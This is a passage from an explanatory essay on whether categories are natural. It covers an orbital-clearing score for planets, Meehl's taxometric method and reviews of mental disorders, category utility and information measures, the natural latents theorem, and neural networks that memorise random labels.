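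They first applied this to the orbits of the 35 most massive bodies, leaving out the Sun. The algorithm put all the moons in one group and everything that orbits the Sun in another. They then removed the moons and grouped the remaining 18 bodies by mass. Two groups and three groups did almost equally well, with average scores of 0.702 and 0.704. Two groups separated the planets from the rest, and three also split the planets into giants and small rocky ones. When they grouped the same bodies by Π, two groups were clearly best, and one of them contained exactly the eight planets.

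These methods are better at comparing numbers of groups than at showing that there are any groups at all. A silhouette score needs a second group for comparison, so it can never show that a single group fits best. Another statistical test gave odds of more than 35 to 1 for two groups over three, but the reported comparison covers only two to five groups, not a single group. The gap in Π, however, is wide enough to see without an algorithm. Adding smaller asteroids to the 18 bodies would not fill it, because they score even lower than Ceres.

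The Solar System is only one system, however. Margot and colleagues calculated Π for 5,443 planets around other stars, and the lowest score was about 85. This is weaker support for a gap than it seems, because telescopes can't yet detect the small bodies that would be on the other side, so the data can't show whether there are medium-sized ones in between.

The clustering paper proposes that a planet, around any star, should have Π above 1 and a mass within certain limits. Two of its authors submitted a version to the IAU as a resolution. As of March 2024, the IAU appeared to have decided against voting on it that year, and the two authors expected no action before 2027.

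### Orbits or geology?

Whether there is a gap also depends on which bodies one includes. Mercury is about twenty times as massive as Eris, and nothing that orbits the Sun directly has a mass in between. But seven moons do, including the Earth's Moon and Saturn's largest moon, Titan. Including moons therefore fills the gap in mass between planets and other bodies, leaving a nearly continuous series.

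Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, argue that astronomers should count moons as planets. From a five-year study of the literature, they conclude that astronomers did so from the Copernican Revolution until the 1920s because of moons' geology. They say the idea that only bodies circling the Sun are planets came from the wider public in the early 1800s, and that astronomers adopted it when few of them were studying planets. They think it is more useful to group bodies by geological complexity, which also helps explain how life could begin.

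Margot and colleagues reply that a moon's orbit is essential to understanding its geology. Io, for example, has volcanoes only because it orbits Jupiter. This is a good reason to record what a body orbits, but it doesn't show that Io and the Earth belong in different categories, because two volcanic worlds can have a great deal in common even if their heat comes from different sources.

The orbital definition has odd consequences too. A body with the Earth's mass, but 400 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, would have a Π just below 1, so it would not be a planet even if its rocks were the same. *Planetesimals To Brown Dwarfs* raises a similar difficulty about planets that escape from their star. Margot points out that scientists often use labels that depend on location, such as "magma" for molten rock underground and "lava" once it reaches the surface.

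Metzger and colleagues could accept every Π value in the table and still deny that clearing an orbit is what matters about planets. As with dolphins and fish, the dispute is over which measurements to use. Geological definitions usually draw their lower boundary at roundness, where there is no equivalent gap. The geological grouping could still be natural, as "dog" can be despite wolfdogs. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* combines the two approaches by keeping the IAU's classes and adding one for large round moons, which it calls "satellite planets".

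### Meehl's test for hidden groups

Psychologists usually have only symptoms and questionnaire answers, none of which reliably shows who has a disorder. Meehl (1965), in *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*, set out a way to look for a hidden group from such evidence. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, suspected that a distinct minority of people, whom he called schizotypes, were prone to schizophrenia. He used the word *taxon* for a class that exists in the world, not one that somebody creates by listing unrelated symptoms.

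His method became known as MAXCOV, for "maximum covariance", and it was the first of a family of *taxometric* methods. *Covariance* measures how far two things vary together. It is positive if people who are above average on one tend to be above average on the other, and zero if there is no such tendency. The method works as follows:

1. Choose three signs of the supposed disorder and measure them in a large number of people.
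2. Line the people up by their score on the first sign and cut the line into slices, such as tenths.
3. Within each slice, calculate the covariance of the other two signs.
4. Plot these covariances from the lowest slice to the highest and look for a peak.

Meehl assumed that the two signs are independent *within* each group. A schizotype with a high score on one sign would be no more likely than other schizotypes to have a high score on the other, and the same would hold among everyone else. If so, any covariance in a slice must come from mixing the groups.

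Suppose that a share P of the people in a slice belong to the taxon, with average scores x₁ and y₁ on the two signs, and that the others average x₂ and y₂. Covariance is the average of the product xy minus the product of the two averages. Because the signs are independent within each group, the average product within a group is just the product of its averages, which gives

covariance = [P·x₁y₁ + (1 − P)·x₂y₂] − [P·x₁ + (1 − P)·x₂] × [P·y₁ + (1 − P)·y₂]

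Multiplying this out and collecting terms leaves

covariance = P(1 − P) × (x₁ − x₂) × (y₁ − y₂)

The differences between the groups stay the same from slice to slice, so only P(1 − P) changes, and this is largest when P is a half. If the groups differ by 2 units on each sign, the covariances are:

| Share of the slice in the taxon (P) | Covariance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 |
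| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 |

Ruscio's *Taxometrics* (2015) illustrates the method with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to non-verbal cues in a group with equal numbers of men and women. The shortest tenth are nearly all women and the tallest tenth nearly all men, so voice pitch and sensitivity hardly covary in either. The middle tenths mix the sexes, and because women tend to score higher on both measures, the two covary there. A curve of covariance against height therefore peaks in the middle.

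Schilling, Watkins and Watkins found that the pooled heights of women and men form a single hump, so a graph of one measurement can show no gap even when there are two groups. MAXCOV can reveal two groups in such cases. It tests for something slightly different from a gap as defined earlier, since the groups may overlap on every measurement taken alone. It also doesn't require anyone to decide which group a particular person belongs to.

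### Curves from a continuum

Now suppose there are no groups. Everyone is somewhere on a single scale of severity, and each sign equals severity plus random error, where severity and the errors all follow bell curves. The other two signs still covary within a slice, because people with the same score on the first sign differ in their true severity. But they differ by the same amount in every slice, so the curve is flat. For example, if severity and each sign's error all have a variance of 1, the covariance is 0.5 in every thin slice.

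Real curves are usually harder to read. If only a tenth of the people in Ruscio's example were men, the sexes would be evenly mixed only among the tallest, and the peak would move to the far right, where it might look like a rise without a peak. A continuum can produce the same shape if most people have low scores and a few have very high ones, as is common with symptoms. The people in the higher slices then vary more, which raises the covariance there even without a second group.

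For decades researchers judged the curves by eye. In 2007 Ruscio and two co-workers introduced a better method. A computer generates two artificial data sets, one from a continuum and one from two groups. Both resemble the real data in sample size, the spread of scores on each sign, and the correlations between signs. The researcher runs the same analysis on all three sets and checks which artificial curve the real one resembles more.

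The result is the *comparison curve fit index*. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* gives the formula:

index = distance from the continuum curve / (distance from the continuum curve + distance from the two-group curve)

If the real curve is 0.06 away from the continuum curve and 0.02 from the two-group curve, the index is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75, which favours two groups. An index near 0 favours a continuum, and researchers commonly treat values between 0.45 and 0.55 as ambiguous. They also average the index over several procedures. Ruscio reports a test on 100,000 artificial samples whose structure was known. The averaged index was ambiguous for 5.2% of them and right for 99.4% of the rest.

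### Most mental disorders look like continua

Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2012), in *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, collected 311 findings from 177 articles, covering more than half a million people. The original researchers concluded that there was a category in 38.9% of these findings. Such conclusions were much rarer in newer and stronger studies, and after adjusting for this, Haslam and his co-authors estimated the true figure at 14%.

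A second review, *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020), combined 317 findings that used the index, from 183 articles. Of these, 240 favoured a continuum, 53 favoured a category and 24 were ambiguous. The average index was about 0.40. Mental disorders were not significantly more likely to look like categories than normal differences in personality and behaviour. Of 185 other findings that didn't use the index, 57.8% favoured a category.

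Schizotypy, Meehl's own example, shows how much the method mattered. Of the 33 findings on schizotypy and related traits that didn't use the index, 29 supported a category, compared with only one of the 11 that used it.

Haslam and colleagues also looked for categories that more than one research group had found and most of the evidence supported. Biological sex met this standard, as it should if the method works. So did alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of aggression), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. The standard was not very demanding, since most of these had only one successful replication.

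Several of these candidates involve addiction or something like it. Haslam and colleagues speculate that experience may sometimes shape people into distinct groups, as Meehl suggested in 1992. For example, a gambling habit that reinforces itself might leave few people between the two groups. Such a group would have a real cause, though not a single gene or germ, as Boyd's theory of natural kinds allows.

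### When the sample creates the category

The index has removed much of the guesswork, but it can't correct for how researchers recruited their participants. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026), in *Categories or dimensions?*, showed this by simulating a continuum with no groups in it. Each simulated person had a level of a trait and scores on three signs of it, and anyone in the top 1% received a diagnosis. A random sample of a thousand people would include only about ten with a diagnosis, so the simulated researchers recruited a thousand diagnosed people separately and merged the two samples.

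The median index over 1,000 runs was 0.88, and it never fell below 0.80. By the usual standards, that is strong evidence for a category, though none existed. When Toffalini and colleagues drew a single sample of 2,000 people from the same continuum, the median was 0.47, which leans towards a continuum but is ambiguous. A clustering method also wrongly chose two groups for the merged samples, but chose one for the unmerged. Merging had added many people from the top of the scale, while people just below the cutoff stayed as rare as before.

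How researchers put their samples together matters most for autism. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 14 taxometric studies of developmental conditions. All the studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a whole found a continuum, and so did both studies of language impairment. Studies of autism as a whole mostly found a category, but all of them used samples that researchers had merged or otherwise selected by diagnosis. Of the 85 analyses in the review, 31 used samples that were known or suspected to be merged, and 20 of those pointed to a category, compared with 8 of the other 54.

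Haslam and colleagues had checked for this problem in 2020 and found no significant relationship between merged samples and the index. Their review covered many more conditions, and the merging in Toffalini's simulation was extreme, although Toffalini and colleagues say it was broadly in line with the studies they reviewed. The evidence leaves the question open for autism. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms* avoided the problem by using four representative surveys of German adolescents, and found a continuum.

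Another criticism is that the method may miss small groups. If a disorder affects one person in a hundred, a sample of 600 will contain about six people with it, too few to produce a peak. Haslam and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results. If it did, studies of patients should point to categories more often than studies of the general public, but the average index for mental disorders was 0.40 among patients and 0.41 in the community. The worry is more serious for language impairment, since each study included fewer than 60 likely cases. One of them still found a continuum after raising that number to about 100.

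Meehl's assumption of independence often fails as well. Answers to two questions about sleep will be related whether or not there is a hidden group, and this extra covariance can make the curve harder to interpret. Such covariance is hard to avoid on a continuum, because any two signs that closely track severity will be related to each other.

The tests also cover only the signs researchers chose to measure. Meehl acknowledged that a population may contain many taxa, depending on which properties one examines. Symptoms that form a continuum may still have a distinct biological cause in some people.

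### Reliable scores without a category

In Toffalini's simulation, each sign captured 77% of the variation in the underlying trait, which most psychologists would consider very good for a questionnaire. The scores would rank people accurately, and two testers would largely agree about who was severely affected, even though the simulated population contained no distinct groups.

*Persistently ambiguous* (Carvalho, Machado and colleagues, 2026) studied suicidal thoughts in two groups of Brazilian adults, using two established questionnaires. The questions within each questionnaire agreed well with one another; reliability was between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. But the average index was 0.46 for one questionnaire and 0.45 for the other, so the researchers could not say whether people with suicidal thoughts form a distinct group.

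The evidence on ADHD is firmer. In the studies that Toffalini and colleagues reviewed, likely cases differed from other people by one to almost four standard deviations on the signs of ADHD, and the results still favoured a continuum. A clinic can diagnose ADHD by setting a cutoff on scores for these signs, which gives the category a sharp boundary without a gap, like "heavier than 5 kg".

That cutoff can still be sensible. Difficulty in daily life increases steadily with the number of ADHD symptoms, with no sudden jump. A health service has to decide who gets treatment, and it can base the decision on how much each person is likely to benefit.

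## Can a category be scored from the statistics of its features?

Meehl's method tests whether a population contains a hidden group, but it doesn't measure how much we learn about a thing by knowing that it belongs to the group. For a natural kind we should learn a lot, because what we know about some members extends to others. One way to score a category is therefore to measure how much better we can guess a thing's features once we know it belongs.

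### Four animals

*Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (Gluck and Corter, 1985) proposed a measure of this gain called *category utility*. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) derives it from a guessing game, assuming that people match their guesses to the frequencies they have seen. If 60% of newspapers have a picture on the front page, people guess "picture" 60% of the time, so the chance that a newspaper has a picture and people guess so is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

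Suppose they then learn that the newspaper is a tabloid, and that 90% of tabloids have a picture on the front. The chance of a correct guess rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, a gain of 0.45. If a third of newspapers are tabloids, the average gain across all newspapers is about 0.15. All tabloids use black ink, but that adds nothing to the gain, because all other newspapers use it too.

The general formula is

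CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

where P(c) is the share of things that are in the category, P(f) is the share of all things that have feature f, and P(f | c) is the share of the category's members that have it. Corter and Gluck also give a version in which the sum runs over every value a feature can take, including "no". This version is fairer for yes-or-no features, because knowing that no snake has legs is as useful as knowing that every dog has them.

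Suppose four animals have three yes-or-no features each, recorded as 111, 111, 000 and 000, and we group identical animals together. The first group contains half the animals, and all of them have every feature. For each feature, the value 1 contributes 1² − 0.5² = 0.75 and the value 0 contributes 0² − 0.5² = −0.25, for a total of 0.5. The three features add up to 1.5, and multiplying by the group's share of the animals, 0.5, gives a score of 0.75. The other group also scores 0.75.

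If each group instead has one 111 and one 000, half of its animals have each feature, the same share as among all four animals. Every term in the sum is then 0.5² − 0.5², so both groups score 0.

Both groupings have sharp boundaries, since each animal is in exactly one group. A detector with a list of the members would correctly score every animal 1 or 0 under either grouping. We couldn't tell from those scores that one grouping lets us predict all three features and the other none.

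Multiplying by P(c) stops the measure from favouring tiny groups. A group of just one 111 animal has perfectly predictable features, but it scores only 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.375. A group of all four animals scores 0, because knowing that an animal is one of the four doesn't help anyone guess its features.

The score also depends on which features are recorded. Suppose a fourth digit records whether an animal lives at an odd-numbered address, so the records become 1111, 1110, 0001 and 0000. Grouping by address scores only 0.25, because it makes one feature predictable, while grouping like with like still scores 0.75. But if the list recorded the address in five different ways (odd, not even, not divisible by two and so on), grouping by address would score higher, at 1.25. Category utility doesn't correct for a padded list of features. Gärdenfors faced the same problem in choosing dimensions, and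 here too the solution has to come from outside the formula.

### Chairs and kitchen chairs

Most people who see a picture of a chair call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called such preferred categories *basic-level* in 1976. Corter and Gluck thought people prefer them because they have the highest category utility.

Two simpler measures can't explain the preference. One is the chance that a thing with a certain feature belongs to the category. The broadest category always does best, because anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The other is the chance that a member of the category has the feature. This tends to favour the narrowest category, since robins are more likely to fly than birds in general. Category utility penalises very broad categories because their members' features are hard to guess,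 and very narrow ones because they seldom apply.

Corter and Gluck tested their idea on features that people had listed for nine basic-level categories, such as apple, chair and guitar. All nine scored higher than the corresponding broader and narrower categories. The three basic kinds of fruit, for example, averaged 1.13, while narrower ones, such as Macintosh apples, averaged 0.69. But "fruit" itself scored 0 only because everything in the population was a fruit. The result depended on what else was in the comparison, because when Corter and Gluck gave each of the broadest categories an imaginary rival that shared none of its features, only five of the nine basic-level categories still scored highest.

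Real basic-level words are also short, common and among the first that children learn, so people might prefer them for those reasons. In 1982, Murphy and Smith avoided this problem by teaching people to name 16 drawings of made-up tools at three levels. People were fastest to confirm names at the middle level, which also had the highest category utility.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Category utility counts correct guesses. A closely related approach counts how much uncertainty remains. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

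H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Two outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.72 bits, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is only 0.08. (Davis's figure of 0.918 bits for the pay of a job came from this formula, with probabilities of two thirds and one third.)

The *mutual information* between the category and the features is the average drop in the features' entropy when we learn a thing's category. The four animals have two equally likely records, so the entropy is 1 bit. Learning an animal's group removes the whole bit if all the animals in each group have the same record, and none of it if each group contains both records equally. Corter and Gluck showed that mutual information and category utility rank categories in almost the same way.

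MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, propose that people learn whichever categories have the most mutual information with the features they experience. Their computer program, a version of an older one called Cobweb, builds a tree of categories from examples, one at a time. It scores the relation between a thing x and a category c as

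log p(x | c) − log p(x)

This is a kind of match score. It is high if things like x are much more common in the category than in general. Its average over all pairs of things and categories, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information. So here a category system's score is an average of match scores. This works only because each match score, unlike a one-to-seven rating of how dog-like a Chihuahua is, already includes p(x), the frequency of things like x in the whole population.

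MacLellan and colleagues compared the program with people's answers in four experiments from three classic studies. In the first study, from 1977, people learned to sort fictional individuals into clubs by age, education and marital status. Both people and the program were then best at classifying the most central examples, even ones they had never seen. In one of the two experiments from the second study, the program's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's confidence, compared with 0.91 for an earlier model. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set the program's main parameter to 1 for the first study, 0.1 for the second and 2 for the third. In the third study, people took a long time to learn the exceptions to each category, but with the parameter below 0.6 the program got them right from the first stage of training. The results are still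 some evidence that people notice the statistics these measures use.

### Shorter descriptions

A category can also be judged by how much it shortens a description. Suppose that 100 animals have three yes-or-no features each, and that half have the record 111 and half 000. Listing every feature of every animal takes 300 bits. If we group animals with identical records, we need only 6 bits to write out the two records and 1 bit per animal to say which group it is in, for a total of 106. If each group instead mixes the two kinds equally, the labels don't help us describe the features, so adding them brings the total to 400 bits.

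This method penalizes having too many categories, because each one needs its own record and having more categories requires longer labels. It also takes the amount of data into account. With only four animals, grouping like with like reduces the description from 12 bits to 10, so the evidence for the grouping is much weaker.

Pothos and Chater used the same idea in 2002 in their *simplicity model*, which describes how similar things are rather than what features they have. Sixteen objects form 120 pairs, which gives 7,140 possible comparisons between two pairs. Recording which pair's objects are more alike takes one bit per comparison. A grouping saves bits if we assume that any two objects in the same group are more alike than any two in different groups. Two groups of eight have 56 pairs within groups and 64 between them, so this assumption gives the results of 56 × 64 = 3,584 comparisons,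 or about half. The model then adds the bits needed to describe the grouping and correct any wrong results.

### What people do with a pile of drawings

If people group things to shorten descriptions, the model should predict which groupings they find obvious. Pothos, Perlman and colleagues tested this model and five others in *Measuring category intuitiveness in unconstrained categorization tasks* (2011). They gave 169 students nine sets of 16 spider-like drawings that differed in body and leg length. The students sorted each set into as many piles as they liked, though no more than necessary. There are about 10.4 billion ways to sort 16 drawings, so a grouping that many people choose is presumably an obvious one.

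| Set of drawings | People who made the most popular grouping | Largest distance within a group | Average distance between group centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tight groups | 60 | 1.41 | 8.05 |
| Three groups | 55 | 2.24 | 8.48 |
| Two groups | 32 | 2.83 | 10.25 |
| Two spread-out groups | 8 | 4.24 | 8.66 |
| Random | 3 | 4.47 | 5.97 |

The tightness of the groups mattered much more than the distance between them. The two spread-out groups were perfectly separate, and their centres were slightly further apart than those of the five tight groups, yet only eight people made the same grouping. When Pothos and colleagues estimated the effects of four characteristics together, tightness had about five times as much weight as separation, though the exact weights are uncertain because they were estimated from only nine sets. Tightness is the opposite of what Lewis called spread, so his model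 is consistent with what people did on this point.

The simplicity model did badly. It reduced the description of the five tight groups to 74.9% of its original length, no better than the 73.1% for the most popular grouping of the random set. The reduction was small because groups of three or four drawings contain few pairs. Four groups of three and one of four have only 18 pairs within groups and 102 between them, so the grouping specifies the results of 1,836 comparisons between a within-group pair and a between-group pair, about a quarter of all the comparisons. A simpler measure, the average distance within groups divided by the average distance between them, did far better. Its correlation with the number of people who agreed was −0.83, compared with −0.21 for the simplicity model, where −1 would be perfect.

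These results are about which groupings people find obvious. The two spread-out groups had a gap between them, but most people sorted the drawings another way. A measure could therefore predict people's sorting very well but be a poor guide to where the gaps are.

### Two conditions for a natural latent

None of these scores shows that two people who think about the world differently should end up with the same categories. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions that would at least guarantee that one person's categories can be translated into the other's.

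A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. For example, whether an animal is a dog or a cat could be a latent, and measurements of its ears and its teeth could be the observations. A latent L is a *natural latent* over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know L, the observations are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
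- **Redundancy.** Each observation alone determines L, so H(L | X₁) = 0 and H(L | X₂) = 0.

Here H(L | X₁) is the average entropy left in L after we observe X₁. Mediation means that L accounts for all the statistical dependence between the observations. Meehl made this assumption about the signs of a disorder within each group. Redundancy means that L contains no information that only one of the observations reveals.

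For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is redundant because we can measure it in any part of the container. It also mediates because, once we know it, learning the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one corner doesn't help us predict those in another.

"Round and green" fails both conditions. Among round green things, the fuzzy ones are mostly tennis balls and the smooth ones are mostly fruit, so texture still helps us predict whether something is edible. We also can't tell whether a thing is round and green from knowing that it is edible. Unlike convexity, these conditions depend on which things exist and how common they are.

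### Why two minds would have to agree

The main theorem is that if a variable R satisfies redundancy and a variable M satisfies mediation, then M determines R. To prove the exact case, suppose M did not determine R. Then for some value of M, R could be either "dog" or "cat". X₁ and X₂ each determine R on their own, so with M at that value, some possible value of X₁ implies "dog" and some possible value of X₂ implies "cat". But X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is fixed, so these two values could occur together. R would then have to be both "dog" and "cat", which is impossible.

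Because a natural latent is redundant, every variable that mediates between the observations determines it. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every combination of observations but explain the observations with different concepts. Suppose Alice sorts animals into dogs and cats, and Bob sorts them into beagles, poodles, Siamese and Persians. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's categories mediate between the observations, his categories can be finer than hers, but none can include both dogs and cats.

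Natural latents are also the only ones with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It trivially mediates, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn any more about X₂ from it. If Alice's latent is to be a function of whatever Bob uses, she must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each determines the other, so they have the same concept under different names.

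Wentworth and Lorell think this may help explain why different minds, possibly including trained neural networks, would arrive at similar concepts. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for how the observations are related, which is useful to a mind with limited memory. The theorem doesn't show that any mind will look for such a summary.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

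### A sure match in a poor category

Approximate natural latents provide a score for a category, which we can compare with the match scores of individual things. Suppose animals come in two equally common kinds, dogs and cats, and we take several readings of each animal, such as ear shape and tooth shape. Each reading indicates the wrong kind 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, so mediation holds exactly. One reading reduces the uncertainty about the kind from 1 bit to 0.08 bits, so redundancy nearly holds.

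If each reading is instead wrong 20% of the time, one reading leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Mediation still holds, but redundancy fails badly because a single reading removes only a little more than a quarter of the uncertainty.

Suppose five readings of one animal in this second case all indicate a dog. Each reading is four times as likely to come from a dog as from a cat (0.8 / 0.2), so the odds that the animal is a dog are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.999. If match is the probability that the animal is a dog, this animal matches "dog" almost perfectly, although the category's score is poor. When readings are wrong only 1% of the time, the category's score is much better, but an animal with a single reading that indicates a dog has a match of only 0.99.

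A single match can also be uncertain when the category's uncertainty is low. With the accurate readings, about 2% of animals get one reading that indicates a dog and another that indicates a cat. Such an animal has a 0.5 probability of being a dog, which is as uncertain as a match can be, even though the category has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty per reading.

### Bundling the readings

The score of 0.72 bits depends on treating each reading as a separate observation. We could instead bundle several readings and treat each bundle as one observation. With readings that are wrong 20% of the time, the uncertainty about the kind falls as the bundles grow:

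| Readings in each bundle | Uncertainty that remains (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.006 |

The figure for five readings is an average over all their possible results. All five agree only about a third of the time, and a three-to-two split leaves as much uncertainty as a single reading. Ten poor readings together do slightly better than one good reading.

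The animals are the same in every row, so the category has no definite score until we specify what counts as an observation. A poor score may mean that dogs and cats hardly differ, or only that the instrument was bad. Bundling readings can help distinguish these two cases. If the readings carry some information about the kind and their errors are independent, large enough bundles will identify the kind almost perfectly.

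Some natural latents exist only when variables are bundled together. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a plain-language essay on the theory, gives the example of three flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. The bias mediates between the flips, but nobody can work it out from a single flip. Any redundant variable would have to depend on the first flip alone, and nobody can tell from the other flips how that one landed, so there is no natural latent. With 1,000 flips in two bundles of 500, either bundle gives a good estimate of the bias, and the bias becomes an approximate natural latent.

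The same essay applies this to dogs, but here the latent is what dogs are like in general, rather than which kind one animal belongs to. We can't learn this from a single dog, because it might have lost a leg. But two random sets of 1,000 dogs would give us nearly the same picture, and once we had that picture, studying one set would tell us little more about the other. This is the sort of summary that a participant in Davis's discussion wanted. The essay says clustering can pick out the dogs in the first place. Otherwise, it would seem circular to define "dog" by what we can learn from sets of dogs.

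### Exact natural latents are rare

Even a 1% error rate rules out an exact natural latent. In the example of the two kinds, every combination of two readings sometimes occurs, including "dog" from the ears and "cat" from the teeth. A variable that either reading alone determined would have to take the same value for all of these combinations, so it would carry no information. Such a variable meets the redundancy condition but fails mediation, because the two readings share about 0.86 bits that it can't explain. The animal's kind meets the mediation condition, but neither reading determines it exactly, so it fails redundancy.

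*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this problem to two older measures from information theory. Gács and Körner's measure is the most information a variable can carry if each observation alone determines it exactly. For our two readings, it is 0 bits. Wyner's measure is the least information a variable needs to mediate between the observations, about 0.98 bits here. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures are equal. They usually aren't, and they never are for two imperfectly correlated measurements that follow bell curves, such as people's heights and weights in a simple model.

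A follow-up essay, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), treats approximation as unavoidable and gives each condition its own error term. In practice, then, a category is a natural latent to some degree, and a yes-or-no answer requires choosing how much error to allow.

### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, which excludes Goodman's puzzle. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue makes different predictions than we do, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that her concepts translate into ours.

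Two people who make *almost* the same predictions can also have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that is supposed to carry a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that it works, so for her the message is a natural latent, because it can be read at both ends. Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and that its output is unrelated to its input, so for him the natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

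One commenter replied that this may be how concepts should behave, since a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly make scientists reorganise a whole subject. Another pointed out that Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds. Both replies seem right to me, and they suggest that the problem is calling 50 bits a small difference. The essay also offers a partial fix, a standard way of constructing latents that limits how far apart two agents' latents can be, though this limit weakens as the number of observations grows.

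Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observations. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. If the observations are two parts of the gas in one piston, the natural latent includes the gas's temperature, pressure and density. If the observations are the two pistons, the natural latent is just the pressure, since only the pressure is the same in both. The essay argues that many ways of dividing a system lead to roughly the same latent. This is plausible for two halves of a container of gas, but harder to be sure of for categories such as "friendship".

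*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises the research for relying on a handful of examples, such as gases, coins, trees and dogs, and for being vague about how the mathematics applies to them. The essay proposes working through a more varied list, including balls, oranges, a particular dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. A commenter suggested adding "chair", but doubted that it was natural, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. In Corter and Gluck's test, "chair" scored higher than both "furniture" and the narrower kinds of chair. It was the best of the categories they compared, but it could still be a poor natural latent.

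## Do neural networks learn natural categories differently from arbitrary ones?

Corter and Gluck could compare "chair" with "furniture" only because people had already listed the features of chairs. A neural network doesn't need such a list, because it learns which features to use from labelled examples. One might therefore hope to measure how natural a category is by how well a network learns it.

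### Learning random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that neural networks can learn arbitrary categories in their training data. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, frogs and trucks. They gave the training photographs random labels, so that "dog" might cover a spaniel, two trucks and a frog, and trained ordinary networks on them.

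With the true labels, one network classified all the training photographs correctly and 86% of new ones. With random labels, it again matched the label on every training photograph, but on only 10% of new ones, which is no better than guessing. Several networks also reduced their training loss to zero on random labels. The loss penalises low-confidence answers as well as wrong ones, so these networks assigned a probability of almost 1 to every random label.

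A trained network is a detector, and these networks gave near-perfect match scores to members of completely arbitrary categories. So a network's confident answers on its training data are not evidence that a category is natural.

Zhang and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each if it has 2n + d adjustable weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. The network above had 1.6 million weights.

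It is harder to explain why the same network does so well on new photographs when the labels are real. Classical theory guarantees good results on new cases when the learner can choose only from a limited set of rules, but a network that can fit random labels has hardly any such limit. Many researchers now suggest that training finds the simplest rule that fits. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to accuracy on new cases. If they are right, we can't yet conclude that a category is natural just because networks find a simple rule for it.

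Networks also pick up some of the structure of the images when the labels are random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the main patterns of variation in a network's weights come to line up with those in the images. Starting from such a network sometimes helped later learning and sometimes harmed it. So a network may have learned useful features from a meaningless category.

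### Do two networks agree about new images?

Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, proposed a test that looks beyond the training data. They train two networks on the same images with the same labels, but from different random starting weights. Then they count how often the two give the same answer for new images. If f₁ and f₂ are the two networks, the *agreement score* of a set of labels is

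AS = average of [f₁(x) = f₂(x)]

where the bracket is 1 if the answers for image x are the same and 0 if they differ. The average runs over new images and over many possible pairs of networks. If two networks agree on four images out of five, for example, the score for that pair is 0.8.

The idea is that if the labels follow some regularity, both networks can learn it and apply it to new images. If the labels follow no regularity, the networks' answers to new images depend on chance differences in training. With two equally common labels, the two networks should then agree about half the time.

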